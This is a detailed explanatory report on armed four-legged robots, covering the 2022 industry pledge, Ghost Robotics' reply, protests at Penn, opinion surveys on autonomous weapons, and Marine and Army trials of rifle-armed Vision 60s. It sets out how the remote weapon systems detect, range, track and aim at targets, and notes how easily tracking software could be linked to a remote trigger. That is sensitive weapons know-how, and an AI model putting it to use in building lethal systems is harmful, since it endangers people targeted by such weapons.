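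| To explore technical features that could reduce the risk | They named no feature and no deadline |

The companies added that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that states use for defence and law enforcement, but did not say whether a new armed military robot would count as an existing technology. They objected to guns on remotely controlled robots as well as autonomous ones, so a human operator would not have made SPUR acceptable to them.

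The international campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, welcomed the promise but pointed out gaps. Its *Robotics industry takes a stand* observed that signatories could still work with armies and police on other types of robot, and that their walking robots could still do surveillance and reconnaissance alongside soldiers. Boston Dynamics belongs to the South Korean group Hyundai, and its promise didn't bind another Hyundai subsidiary, Hyundai Rotem, which was developing an armed multi-legged robot for counter-terrorism.

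Military Times was sceptical of the words "when possible". Software is even harder to control. *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) acknowledged that Open Robotics' permissive licences were a difficulty. Such licences generally let anyone, including an arms maker, use the software for any purpose without further permission.

Events since then have exposed the same weakness in hardware, because an army can buy a robot and attach a weapon even if the manufacturer keeps its pledge. Videos show the Chinese army testing armed Unitree robots. 34th Street Magazine described this as a collaboration between Unitree and the army, which would break the pledge, but the videos alone do not prove that Unitree helped. Poulson writes that the US Marine Corps also fixed an anti-armour rocket launcher to a Unitree robot for an experiment in September 2023.

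### Ghost Robotics' reply

Ghost Robotics did not sign the letter. On its website, the company applauds the letter's spirit but complains that the signatories never defined "general purpose". That criticism is right, but the company also attributes to them a line that does not appear in the letter, "general purpose legged robots should never be weaponized". The signatories only promised not to arm their own robots and asked others to make similar pledges. Since Ghost Robotics sells the same Vision 60 to civilian and military customers, the robot would probably count as general-purpose under any ordinary definition, and signing would have meant giving up SPUR.

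Ghost Robotics still mainly argues that elected governments, not individual companies, should decide whether to allow armed robots. It cites the Pentagon's autonomy policy and the State Department's control of exports. The argument has some merit, because voters can remove a government but not a robotics company's board, and six boards that ban a weapon could later reverse their decision.

A law that permits a product does not oblige anyone to make it, and companies routinely refuse lawful business. The six signatories also asked policymakers to prohibit misuse, so they were not trying to replace the government. The reference to export controls is weaker than it sounds, because the company says US arms export rules don't cover the bare Vision 60. If the company waits for the government to act while some government rules don't cover its robot, no one may end up making the decision.

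Ghost Robotics also defends itself by arguing that robots take risks in place of people. Jiren Parikh said in 2021 that the company wanted "to keep our people from getting hurt" and was happy for customers to add a weapon if their job required one. His successor, Gavin Kenneally, told 34th Street Magazine much the same in 2026.

This is a strong argument for sending a robot into a dangerous building first, but a weaker one for arming it, since an unarmed robot can also look round the corner and draw fire. A gun helps in the narrower case where someone would otherwise have to expose himself to take a necessary shot. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, quoted in The Baffler, goes further and argues that autonomous robots could behave more humanely than soldiers because they need no instinct for self-preservation and so have no reason to shoot first. A remote operator has a similar advantage if the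 video is clear enough to show what is happening.

The usual objection is that making attacks safer for soldiers may make attacks more frequent. If robots halved the number of soldiers killed per raid and commanders then ordered twice as many raids, the same number of soldiers would die as before, but people would be raided twice as often. Neither the company nor its critics have offered data on whether commanders would respond this way to legged robots.

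### The campaign at Penn

The sharpest opposition to Ghost Robotics came after the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported in March 2024 that Israel's army was using Vision 60s in Gaza, and it had little to do with SPUR. A campaign called Shut Down Ghost Robotics began soon afterwards at Penn. The company then had its offices at Pennovation Works, a university site for start-ups. The campaign's petition asked Penn to cut all financial, logistical and academic ties with the company and to evict it.

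On 13 April, a march through West Philadelphia ended outside the company's offices. On 25 April, students from several universities set up a protest camp on Penn's main green. The camp's demands, published by Mondoweiss (2024), included "ending all ties with Ghost Robotics". *Penn Sweeps Encampment* (Bartlett, Sohn and colleagues, 2024) reports that the camp lasted until 10 May, when police in riot gear arrested 33 people. In June, about a dozen demonstrators entered an engineering building to deliver the petition, which by then had over 3,000 signatures. Six were cited for trespassing (The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2025).

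The campaigners made some mistakes about the hardware. Their petition calls the rifle at the 2021 show a submachine gun, and the camp's organisers wrote of "drone-mounted robot dogs", although the dog carried the drone. Their central claim, about the Israeli army's use of the robots, has better support. Ghost Robotics named Israel as a customer in 2022, and Poulson, citing Haaretz, says the army bought four or more robots. However, The Daily Pennsylvanian said it could not confirm that the army used them. In spring 2024, Billy Penn found no news reports of the robots carrying weapons in Gaza, where they searched buildings and tunnels. There is separate footage from Israel of armed Vision 60s. The campaigners objected to the robots helping soldiers find people to capture or kill, even if the robots were unarmed.

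At Penn, people also argued about what a university owes the public. A student activist told 34th Street Magazine that scientists had always known that the government paid for research and expected it to serve American power in return. Michael Horowitz, a Penn political scientist who worked at the Pentagon in 2023 and 2024, answered that many students benefit from defence money through summer jobs and research projects. "Anybody at Penn that's building a weapon, they're not doing it on Penn's time," he said. Even if that is true, it does not answer the demand about renting space to a company whose robots can carry weapons.

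Ghost Robotics announced on 22 January 2025 that it would leave Pennovation for a larger site elsewhere in Philadelphia, citing growth. The campaign had wanted the company to leave, but The Daily Pennsylvanian did not report an eviction. Academic links also survived, and the GRASP Lab still listed the company in its start-up directory in 2026.

The protests probably made the company more secretive. Poulson found in 2025 that it was withholding its new address and had locked its press email and its X account. Fear of vandalism may be part of the reason. An anonymous post on an activist website described spray-painting Kenneally's home in July 2024, and there was a similar incident at the company's offices the next day.

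### What surveys have measured

No published survey seems to have covered attitudes to armed four-legged robots. Few studies have examined how people see four-legged robots at all, according to *Safe Spot* (2024), which compares how safe people feel around a robot dog when it behaves dominantly or submissively.

It would not be hard to find out whether the legs themselves alarm people. Researchers could randomly give each respondent one of four descriptions: a gun on legs or on wheels, with either a person or software choosing the targets. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 50% support, at the usual 95% confidence level, each group needs

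n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385 people,

or about 1,540 in all. That is roughly half the size of an ordinary Gallup poll on AI weapons.

Among the nearest substitutes is a Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults, conducted in April and May 2025. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported that 48% opposed developing AI-enabled weapons for military conflicts and 39% supported it. Support rose to 53% when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was developing such weapons. A simple random sample of this size has a margin of error under two points, so the 14-point rise is far too big to be chance. Many people's opposition evidently depended on what rivals were doing. The question also covered a very wide range of weapons, which might not include a rifle that a person aims by remote control.

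For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked more precise questions in a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). In every country, the lowest-rated use was a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention", but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain, where it was 3.89. Respondents gave higher ratings to AI that only suggested attack options, and removing the human lowered support more for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones.

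The survey found unease about machines that kill without supervision, but not general alarm about military AI. Respondents who rejected such machines on principle rated the fully autonomous weapon lower, but their average rating of all six uses was hardly different from anyone else's once the researchers controlled for other attitudes. People who considered AI in general more dangerous were slightly more supportive of military AI. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some may think their own army must have a dangerous technology, but they cannot test this with their survey.

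For a robot like SPUR, the more relevant comparison is between remote control and autonomy. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, cites a 2015 Open Roboethics Institute survey in which 71% of respondents would rather their country used remotely operated weapons than lethal autonomous ones. If attacked, 60% would also rather face the remotely operated kind. The figures are old, and some respondents may have preferred one kind of weapon while wanting neither. But they suggest that the makers' assurance about a human operator addressed something people care about, and that headlines calling the armed robot autonomous probably made it sound worse to many readers.

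Researchers have disputed for a decade how much the wording of survey questions affects support for autonomous weapons. The same review describes a 2015 American experiment in which 41% supported the weapons when they were presented as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives, and 61% did when they were presented as more effective and as protection for American soldiers. In Duck of Minerva (2016), a researcher whose 2013 survey had found most Americans opposed to such weapons criticised a new study by Horowitz that found the opposition softer. A question that gives no reasons records people's first reaction, while one that gives reasons shows how far they can be persuaded. Neither is obviously the public's real opinion, but Ghost Robotics' argument about protecting soldiers is the kind that seems to persuade people.

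Newer experiments suggest that some objections are firmer than others. In two American surveys, Horowitz and Maxey (*Morally opposed?*, 2026) found that moral conviction was common, but that some people's views depended on results, especially on whether the weapons protected civilians. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues (*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*) ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected respondents similarly in all four countries, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

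## The Marine special operations evaluation of Onyx SENTRY

SPUR had no known military user, but a different armed Vision 60 gained one in May 2024. That month at SOF Week, a special operations trade fair in Tampa, Florida, Eric Shell, head of business development at Onyx Industries, said that MARSOC had two of the robots fitted with his company's gun system, SENTRY. Altman and Parken (2024), in *Rifle-Armed Robot Dogs Now Being Tested By Marine Special Operators*, reported his account for The War Zone on 7 May and added MARSOC's reply the next day. Most public knowledge of the trial comes from that article.

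According to Shell, one gun fired the AK-47's 7.62 × 39 mm cartridge and the other fired 6.5 mm Creedmoor, the cartridge SPUR used. He said the robots were "doing tunnel work, as well as perimeter security", but could not say where. Onyx had also released a video that, according to Altman and Parken, shows one of MARSOC's robots.

Shell was selling SENTRY to possible buyers at a fair, and naming a special operations unit as a customer could help him do that. He was in a better position to know which guns Onyx had supplied than what the Marines did with them afterwards.

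### The trigger, the mount and the software

One of SENTRY's three main parts is the Remote Actuated Weapon (RAW), the lower half of a rifle, which an operator can fire remotely. In rifles of the American M16 family, the lower half holds the trigger mechanism and magazine, and the upper half holds the barrel and bolt. Onyx supplies the lower half, and the customer adds an upper half. Soldier Systems Daily's *ONYX Remotely Actuated Weapon* (2022) gave the RAW's weight as under 4 lb (1.8 kg). On a Vision 60, that leaves roughly 8 kg for the barrel, ammunition, mount, cameras and computer.

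Swapping the upper half changes the calibre, within limits. A 6.5 mm Creedmoor round is about 72 mm long, which is too long for the magazines of the smaller rifles that fire the 56 mm Kalashnikov round, so MARSOC's two robots probably carried two sizes of RAW.

In October 2022 the RAW was at level 6 on the nine-level scale the Pentagon uses to rate a technology's maturity. Level 6 means a working prototype, and level 9 means equipment that has worked in real missions.

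The second part is the X360, a motorised mount that turns through a full circle and has 40 degrees of vertical movement. The operator can set left and right limits on where the gun may fire, according to *X360 Gimbal*, a product page from the French distributor Scopex. A person can move the mount by remote control or through a cable, or an algorithm can move it.

Those limits are simpler to apply on a tripod than on a robot. Scopex's *Remote Tactical Sentry System* describes SENTRY on a tripod, which stays where soldiers put it. If a robot turns 30 degrees, a limit measured from its body turns with it. At 200 m, the edge of the permitted sector moves by about 100 m, perhaps onto a friendly position. Software can correct for this by tracking the robot's heading, but it is unclear whether SENTRY does so.

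The mount's vertical range is ample for aiming at people and vehicles but limited for drones. If the mount can tilt 40 degrees upwards, it cannot aim at a drone flying at a height of 100 m once the drone is within a horizontal distance of 100 / tan 40° ≈ 119 m. If it tilts only 20 degrees up and 20 down, that distance grows to about 275 m. The robot might gain a few degrees by tilting its body. Shell said the software could lock on to drones, but this does not mean the system can shoot them down.

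The third part, the Digital Imaging System, finds targets using a daylight camera, a heat-sensing camera and a small computer that analyses the pictures on the spot. Onyx developed SENTRY with a partner, OKSI, according to a company press release in sUAS News' *Onyx Competes in AFWERX Challenge, Presents SENTRY RWS Remote Weapon System* (2024). OKSI calls the imaging system "our" product in its *Intelligent Remote Weapon System*, so the software that detects and tracks people probably comes from OKSI rather than Onyx.

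It was also a recent addition. When Soldier Systems Daily saw the RAW in October 2022, Onyx was still working on software to identify for the user what was in the system's view. Onyx launched SENTRY in 2023, so the complete system was at most about 16 months old when Shell spoke in Tampa.

### From scanning to the operator's decision

If Marines left the robot beside a track outside their camp at night, the operator would set the edges of a sector and the mount would sweep the cameras back and forth across it. Onyx also advertised "slew-to-cue", in which the mount turns by itself towards something another sensor has detected. The X360 appears to carry the rifle and the cameras together. If so, the barrel would also sweep across anyone in the sector, including Marines returning from patrol, and their safety would depend on the trigger not being pulled.

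SENTRY's software detects objects and assigns them to categories. The categories Shell mentioned (drones, people and vehicles) describe what an object is rather than whether it is a threat. OKSI advertises that SENTRY reports "any threat", but neither company has shown that the software can tell a gunman from a shepherd.

Next the software locks on to the figure and tracks it as it moves. If the gun and cameras share a mount, following the figure with the camera also keeps the gun pointed roughly at it. OKSI and Onyx do not explain whether the software raises the barrel to allow for distance.

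The system can at least estimate distance. OKSI advertises "passive ranging", which means measuring distance without sending out a laser beam that an enemy might notice. OKSI does not give its method, but a common one compares how big something looks with how big such things usually are:

distance ≈ real height / angle it fills (in radians).

A man 1.75 m tall who spans a quarter of a degree, or 0.0044 radians, is about 400 m away. If he is crouching and only 1.1 m high, he spans the same angle at about 250 m, and a program that assumes he is standing overestimates the distance by 150 m. OKSI uses the distance estimate to place targets on ATAK, a map application that US troops share, so this error could put the marker on the wrong building.

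The system then alerts the operator, who looks at the picture and decides whether to engage. Shell did not explain what happens between the decision and the shot. The operator may fire the rifle directly, or the software may wait for a steady aim and then fire. In the second case, a man who dropped his rifle just after the operator approved the shot could still be shot.

SENTRY's software spots and follows targets and probably does much of the aiming, work that SPUR's operator did manually, according to its makers. A person still decides whether to shoot, so SENTRY is a human-in-the-loop weapon if Onyx's account is right.

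An operator who relies on alerts can reject a false one but can't correct for a person the software misses. If the software missed one person in twenty, that share would reach the camp unnoticed unless somebody was also watching the video.

Shell said that operators could use SENTRY over "any comms network" and "from anywhere in the world". A signal sent through a geostationary satellite travels at least 72,000 km each way, which takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. The operator's command therefore reaches the gun at least 0.48 seconds after the cameras recorded the scene he was responding to. Because the tracking software runs beside the cameras, it can keep the gun on a moving target during the delay, but it would not detect that the target had just put his hands up.

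Keeping contact with the robot is harder in tunnels because radio signals fade quickly underground and around corners. SENTRY can use radios that relay each other's messages, so troops could leave a chain of them behind the robot. Shell did not say how MARSOC kept contact with a robot in a tunnel, or whether it ever sent one in with a loaded gun.

### MARSOC's answer

MARSOC said in its statement of 8 May that it was evaluating the robot as "one of many pieces of technology" in its work on ground robots. "MARSOC is not fielding this capability at this time," it added. Weapons were one of many potential payloads, along with surveillance sensors and electronic warfare equipment, which detects or jams an enemy's signals. MARSOC also wrote that Onyx's comments "may be more indicative of their current or future offerings", which suggests that Shell might have been describing the company's products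 rather than MARSOC's evaluation.

| Shell's claim | MARSOC's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MARSOC has Vision 60s | It is evaluating the "Q-UGV", Ghost Robotics' term for the robot | Confirmed in substance |
| Two of them carry SENTRY, in two calibres | Weapons are one of many potential payloads | Unanswered |
| They are in use in tunnels and on perimeters | The robot is under evaluation, with many possible uses, and MARSOC is not fielding it | Qualified |
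| Software finds targets and a person decides whether to shoot | MARSOC follows all Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons | Unanswered |
| An operator can be anywhere in the world | Onyx may have been describing its own products | Unanswered |

MARSOC neither confirmed nor denied Shell's account of the guns, but he was probably right. He gave a number and two calibres, which MARSOC could easily have denied when it responded to his remarks. The video is weaker evidence than it looks, because Onyx released it and only Onyx has linked the robot in it to MARSOC.

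The disagreement over use is smaller than it first appears. When Marines test a robot in a training tunnel, they are evaluating it, and a salesman could also fairly call this tunnel work. That would mislead only listeners who thought he meant a real operation. Two robots with different guns are enough for a trial but far too few to equip a force, so the number fits MARSOC's description of an evaluation better than the phrase "in use".

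MARSOC promised to follow policy but did not say who or what would detect a target, aim or fire the weapon. That promise is not an admission that SENTRY is an autonomous weapon. The only account of a human in the loop still comes from the vendor. MARSOC had its own reasons to be brief, since it may only be trying the robots out and would not welcome a headline about armed robot dogs.

MARSOC may have had a larger role with armed quadrupeds than its statement suggests. That same week, White's *US special forces testing lethal Q-UGVs* quoted an unnamed defence source as saying that MARSOC was leading an effort within US Special Operations Command that included weapons for four-legged robots. The source also said that armed robots on wheels and tracks seemed to be "on a back burner". White dropped both remarks from an updated version of the article without explaining why. The weapons in that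 effort were a grenade launcher and a shotgun from another company, Skyborne Technologies, so even if the source was right, the effort was not the same as the SENTRY trial.

### The claim about Dyess Air Force Base

Shell also said that an unspecified number of Vision 60s with SENTRY were part of perimeter security experiments at Dyess Air Force Base in Texas. MARSOC, which does not run the base, did not address this claim, and the Air Force does not appear to have confirmed it.

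Dyess Air Force Base's *Robot dogs modernize security patrols at Dyess* (2022) announced that its security squadron would start training with newly bought Ghost Robotics machines on 5 August 2022, and that the robots should give early warning of possible threats. The squadron's commander spoke of helping his guards to "find, fix and finish". In military usage, "finish" generally means capture or kill, but he was talking about what the guards would do, and the announcement mentions no weapon on the robots. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that, according to the Air Force, the robots had only a watchdog role. A Ghost Robotics spokesman, Michael Subhan, gave the newspaper a long list of things the Vision 60 could carry, from thermal cameras to devices for disabling bombs, but he did not mention rifles, although his company had exhibited one less than a year earlier.

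These reports are from almost two years before Shell's remark, so they cannot disprove it. In the meantime, Onyx had been trying to interest the Air Force in SENTRY. On 18 January 2024 it demonstrated the system in Las Vegas to AFWERX, the service's innovation arm, at an event about equipment for improvised bases. In the press release that sUAS News carried, Onyx's chief executive, Zach Pyle, said SENTRY "could be applied" by the Air Force and Space Force, which suggests that the firm was still looking for a trial. A trial could have started at Dyess by May.

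It did not necessarily involve a gun. Onyx sells a version of SENTRY with the mount and cameras but no weapon, and Shell gave calibres only for MARSOC's robots. A Vision 60 with extra cameras would fit both what he said and the watchdog role the Air Force had described.

### How retellings changed the story

The German site heise online made the most serious error in *U.S. Marines test autonomous robot dog with weapon system*, which reported that the robots could engage targets without human permission in a mode called "Assign and Forget". Shell never said this to Altman and Parken, and their article does not contain the phrase. In its sales material, OKSI writes that its imaging system lets an operator "assign and forget, or actively control" any remotely operated system. Scopex's sales material repeats the phrase for SENTRY and adds that the weapon can "operate autonomously or be controlled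 remotely".

OKSI's phrase "assign and forget" probably means that an operator can give the mount a sector or a target to watch and then stop steering it, not that the system fires on its own. OKSI says the system autonomously scans, detects, classifies, tracks and reports, but does not list firing. The company also applies the phrase to any remotely operated system, which would include an unarmed camera. In January 2024, Onyx had also advertised SENTRY as automating detection and recognition "while keeping the human in the loop".

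The scenario heise online described is still technically plausible. A robot with SENTRY already carries software that can follow a person and a trigger that works by remote command. Connecting the two would require much less work than building either. A safety tester would need to know whether a physical barrier keeps them apart or only software that somebody could change. Neither Onyx nor MARSOC has said publicly which it is.

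heise online also told its readers that the Marines did not want to use the autonomous function. MARSOC had said only that it followed Pentagon policy, and had not mentioned such a function, let alone turned one down.

SOFX's *US Marine Special Ops Evaluates Armed Robotic Dogs for Future Combat Roles* (2024) stated as fact that the robots were not autonomous weapons and needed explicit human approval before firing, but this was Onyx's claim, and MARSOC had not vouched for it. SOFX also called the evaluation "rigorous", although neither Shell nor MARSOC had described how it worked.

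Some of the confusion began with the original article. Altman and Parken called SENTRY an "autonomous weapon system" just before explaining that a human decides whether to engage. Army Recognition's *US Marine Special Forces Tests New Robot Dogs with Weapon Systems* (2024) kept the label, described the robots as "in service with MARSOC" and left out MARSOC's statement. It may have used the version of the article from before the update. On 10 May, two days after MARSOC denied fielding the robots, the Polish magazine Altair reported in *Uzbrojone robopsy w MARSOC* (2024) that the command had begun operating them.

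The AI software analyses camera images, and the rifle is an ordinary one with a remote trigger, but other outlets misunderstood the hardware. The Defense Post's *US Marines Test Robot Dogs With AI-Enabled Rifles* placed the AI in the gun, and Abaire's *AI-armed, four-legged automatons are Vision 60 quadrupedal Unmanned Ground Vehicles (UGVs)* referred to "AI-powered rifles". The Defense Post also said that the RAW, which fires the gun, helped to scan for people, and it described a test that had already finished. iHLS' *US Marines Test Robot Dogs with AI Rifles* copied the mistake about scanning and added that MARSOC had itself "revealed" the tests, which made a salesman's remark sound like an official announcement.

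The Decoder's *Rifle-carrying robot dogs first shown in 2021* was more careful and included MARSOC's position, but presented the 2021 exhibit as an early version of the same system, even though SPUR and SENTRY came from different companies. By June, AOL's *How killer robot dogs could become weapons of mass destruction* had turned the product's name into a type of weapon, describing the Marines' guns as "based on sentry automatic machine guns". Shell had not mentioned machine guns or automatic fire.

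### No public result

As of late 2026, neither MARSOC nor Onyx appears to have published results, announced a follow-up or said whether the evaluation has ended. There are no public figures for how often the software detected a person or raised a false alarm, or how often the link failed, and there is no public record of whether the guns fired any live rounds.

The lack of news does not prove that MARSOC rejected SENTRY. In 2024 the Pentagon routinely announced contracts worth $7.5 million or more. Each robot cost about $160,000 without a gun, so it would have taken roughly 47 to reach that threshold, and a special operations unit could have bought a few dozen without an announcement. But Gavin Kenneally acknowledged in December 2025 that the US military still had no formal requirement for four-legged robots, which makes a large purchase unlikely.

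Michael Boyle, who wrote the book *The Drone Age*, told AOL in 2024 that robot dogs were mostly "exquisite prototypes". He said developers had concentrated on keeping them stable and moving at a reasonable speed over difficult ground, and that armies were not yet using armed ones regularly.

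## Army exercises with a rifle turret and footage from Israel

The regular Army has been more open than MARSOC about its armed Vision 60. Army photographers published captioned pictures of the robot from two exercises in 2024, so there is little doubt about the hardware, the places or the dates, but it is much less clear how the gun finds a target and who fires it.

### Lone Wolf and SPARROW

At a reception for lawmakers on 26 July 2023, the Army displayed a Vision 60 under the name "Lone Wolf". Bhavanjot Singh worked on autonomy for weapons at the Combat Capabilities Development Command (DEVCOM), which develops the Army's equipment. He told Roaten (2023) that the Army was fitting the robot with reconnaissance sensors and exploring whether it could carry the XM7 infantry rifle. He valued the robot because it could cross ground that might stop wheeled vehicles.

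The Army had already mounted an M4A1 carbine, a short relative of the M16, on one of Ghost Robotics' machines, according to The Defense Post. An M4A1 weighs roughly a kilogram less than an XM7 and has less recoil, which is an advantage on a robot that can carry only 10 kg. A DEVCOM spokesman told Military.com that such demonstrations "don't necessarily represent or result in formal service-wide research programs or investments".

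By May 2024 the Army had another version. PEO Soldier, the office that buys soldiers' equipment, released a picture of Brigadier General Chris Schneider controlling a Vision 60 fitted with a light remote weapon station called SPARROW. He was visiting Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey, home of DEVCOM's Armaments Center. The military website Spotter Up reproduced the picture's caption and added that the Army had developed SPARROW itself and that the mount could take various existing weapons, including the XM7. Its writer was surprised to see SPARROW in public, since people had discussed it in "hushed tones". It is unclear from the picture whether the general fired anything or only steered the robot. SPARROW and Lone Wolf may share parts, but the captions do not connect them.

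### An anti-drone exercise at Fort Drum

Lone Wolf next appeared at Operation Hard Kill, which the 10th Mountain Division and the Armaments Center ran at Fort Drum, New York, from 24 July to 9 August 2024. The U.S. Army's *10th Mountain Division Transforms the Tactical Advantage in Autonomous Surveillance* (2024) described the event as a live-fire exercise that would make the base a leading centre for training against drones. The military was looking for cheaper ways to shoot down drones, and guns were an obvious candidate because even the Army's relatively inexpensive Coyote interceptor missile cost about $100,000 a shot.

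*Robot Dog With Gun Turret For Hunting Aerial Drones Being Tested*, an article from The War Zone (TWZ), gives the most careful reading of the pictures. A small turret above the robot's front end held a rifle from the AR-15 family, which includes the M16 and M4. The large sight on top of the rifle had "Lone Wolf" written on its side, and the size of its lens suggested that it could detect heat. A laser aiming device was attached to the gun, and what looked like a small video camera stood on a mast at the back. The turret had the logo of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, which often builds prototypes for the military. Poulson says the laboratory made the mount.

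TWZ concluded that the robot was there to hunt drones. The setting and the thermal sight made this a sensible guess, but such a sight is just as useful for finding people at night, and the Army's captions do not describe the robot shooting at a drone.

A drone hunter would also need some way of knowing where to look. The sky above a flat horizon covers about 20,600 square degrees, so searching all of it through a sight with a view 5 degrees wide and 4 degrees high would take about a thousand separate looks. Anti-drone guns therefore usually rely on a radar or another sensor to point them in roughly the right direction. A wheeled Rheinmetall robot at the same exercise, armed with two miniguns, seems to have had a small radar. TWZ did not report one on the Vision 60 and could not tell whether sensors elsewhere were able to direct its gun.

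### Ground targets at Red Sands

A photograph in *CENTCOM and Saudi Arabian Armed Forces Conduct Third Iteration of Red Sands* (De Dios, 2024) shows the same configuration in Saudi Arabia on 18 September, less than seven weeks after the Fort Drum pictures. De Dios took it at the Red Sands Integrated Experimentation Center, where American and Saudi forces test defences against drones. In his caption, he describes the robot as going "over rehearsals" and does not mention the rifle.

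Journalists again took the robot for an anti-drone weapon. Military.com updated its article *Army Testing Robot Dogs Armed with Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rifles in Middle East* (2024) after US Army Central, the Army's headquarters for the region, corrected this point. A spokesman said the robot was one of several "non-counter-sUAS" systems, meaning those not for countering small unmanned aircraft systems, tested alongside 15 counter-drone platforms. He also said its gun had engaged several static ground targets, but declined to discuss what the Army might use it for.

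These statements are consistent with each other and come from the headquarters responsible for the test, so the reports that the robot hunted drones at Red Sands were almost certainly wrong. The mistake persisted after the correction, partly because Military.com did not change its opening paragraph, which calls the robot a "fresh counter-drone capability". TechRadar's *US Army tests a new AI-powered robot dog* said the robot could shoot down drones, and also dated the test to May.

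The spokesman was referring only to Red Sands. DEVCOM did not answer Military.com's questions, so the robot's purpose at Fort Drum is still unclear. The Army may have tested it against drones there and given it an easier task in Saudi Arabia, or it may have used the robot as a ground weapon at both anti-drone events.

The jobs are very different. Take a drone crossing at 15 metres per second, 200 m away. A bullet from an M16-type rifle needs about a quarter of a second to get there, and the drone covers nearly 4 m in that time, so the gun has to point about one degree ahead of it. The turret also has to keep turning smoothly at

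15 / 200 = 0.075 radians per second, or about 4.3 degrees per second.

Static targets require neither. Hits on them would show that the turret could hold a rifle steady enough at some distance, but the spokesman did not give the distance or the number of hits.

The Aviationist's *Robot Dogs, UGVs and Apaches Downing Drones with Hellfires* (2024) took a yellow device on the rifle's muzzle as a sign that it was a training variant of the M4A1. The device was probably a blank-firing adapter, which partly blocks the barrel so that a rifle can reload itself when firing blanks. Soldiers attach these adapters to ordinary rifles and remove them again, so a rifle fitted with one for a rehearsal could still have fired live rounds at ground targets on another day.

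### What "AI-enabled" rested on

The claim that the gun used artificial intelligence goes back to one official caption, in *10th Mountain Division and DEVCOM collaborate to counter UAS threats* (Estrada, 2024). The photograph shows a sergeant filming the robot at Fort Drum on 1 August, and the caption describes the robot's weapon as "an artificial intelligence-enabled rifle operated by industry partners". The sergeant, Novinska (2024), published a one-minute video the same day without mentioning AI. *Operation Hard Kill* (Bowers, 2024), photographed a week later, shows another soldier examining what Bowers calls the "Lone Wolf weapon-system".

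| Caption | Description of the weapon | AI | Who worked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novinska, video, 1 August | None | Not mentioned | Not stated |
| Estrada, photograph, 1 August | "artificial intelligence-enabled rifle" | Mentioned, not explained | "industry partners" |
| Bowers, photograph, 8 August | "Lone Wolf weapon-system" | Not mentioned | A sergeant "examines" it |
| De Dios, photograph, 18 September | None | Not mentioned | Not stated |

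Estrada, a public affairs officer at the exercise, may well have been repeating what the engineers told him. He probably had some basis for the phrase "AI-enabled", since software that recognises and follows objects was common in gunsights by then. But the phrase could mean that the software drew boxes around possible targets, kept the barrel on one of them, or chose the moment to fire. Military.com wrote of an "unspecified AI system" that could "supposedly" identify, track and engage drones. The test at Red Sands did not require any AI, because a person with a joystick can aim at a stationary target.

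If Estrada's caption is right, employees of a company or laboratory operated the gun at Fort Drum while soldiers helped with or watched a demonstration, so this was not a unit using its own weapon. TWZ thought the Army's video showed people controlling the gun remotely with tablet-like devices.

That makes a human operator likely but does not show what the operator did. A tap on a tablet might fire the rifle, approve a shot that the software then times, or simply tell the turret which object to follow. All three look the same on film, and a gun that needs no tap looks the same in a still photograph. To tell them apart, an outsider would need the system's log of when the software marked a target, a person touched the screen and the rifle fired. The Aviationist rightly wrote that the degree of autonomy was not known.

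### The Army's robots since 2024

The Armaments Center kept buying the robots. In February 2025 it paid Ghost Robotics $3.2 million for a "Wolfpack" of Vision 60s, according to Poulson's *A Philadelphia company's obscured support for killing Palestinians with autonomous flying bombs*. That would buy 20 robots at about $160,000 each, or more than 50 at the $60,000 each that the Army Research Laboratory later agreed to pay for two.

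Poulson does not report any weapons in the purchase, and Singh's team had also been using the robot to carry sensors. The pack was therefore not necessarily for carrying guns, although the buyer's speciality and the echo of "Lone Wolf" suggest it.

On 10 December 2025, Gavin Kenneally told Janes that Ghost Robotics expected new funding in 2026 for a contract with DEVCOM. He was promoting a robotic arm for forcing entry and disposing of bombs, which the company had developed after feedback from the Army, Marine Corps and Air Force. By then the Army had demonstrated a robot and later bought a batch of them, but it still had no formal requirement for any, armed or unarmed.

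The Armaments Center has also put guns on larger machines. It helped deliver an armed Hunter WOLF, a wheeled ground robot, to a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division for a demonstration, as Soldier Systems' *Armaments Center Partners with Industry to Explore Concepts for Integrating Lethal Payloads* reported. To shoot at drones, the centre adapted aiming software from a cancelled helicopter programme for a remote weapon station on a vehicle. The U.S. Army's *Army Armaments Center develops new counter-UAS capability* credits this gun with defeating small moving targets while the vehicle is moving, using data from the vehicle's sensors. That is a much more specific anti-drone claim than the Army ever made for Lone Wolf. A vehicle also suits such a weapon better than a 51 kg robot does, because it can carry a heavier gun, more ammunition and a radar.

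### Israeli television footage

Vision 60s had apparently fired rifles on camera in Israel before the Army's 2024 exercises. 34th Street Magazine describes a 2023 Israeli television segment in which the robots fire assault rifles "wildly into the distance". Poulson reports that by the end of 2023, the Israeli company Robotican was promoting the robots' use in Gaza, partly with footage of them firing assault rifles. In December it advertised a report by the TV station Channel 13 under a headline about an electric dog in the Hamas tunnels "that can neutralize charges and shoot".

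The two accounts probably concern the same footage. Together they make it likely that someone mounted a rifle on a Vision 60 and fired it, but neither identifies the place, the soldiers, the gun mount or the target. Neither explains who fired the rifle or how.

Their details suggest a demonstration more than a battle. The headline was about what the robot can do, and one would expect to see it shooting into the distance on a range. Robotican also had a commercial interest in the robot. *Robotican to Distribute Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 Quadruped Unmanned Ground Vehicle* (Boguslavsky, 2024) reported the company's February 2024 announcement that it had become the exclusive Israeli distributor of the Vision 60.

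Footage of a robot firing, even at people, can be entirely staged, as was the shooting of the two armed men in Ghost Robotics' promotional video, filmed by the production company TacGas.

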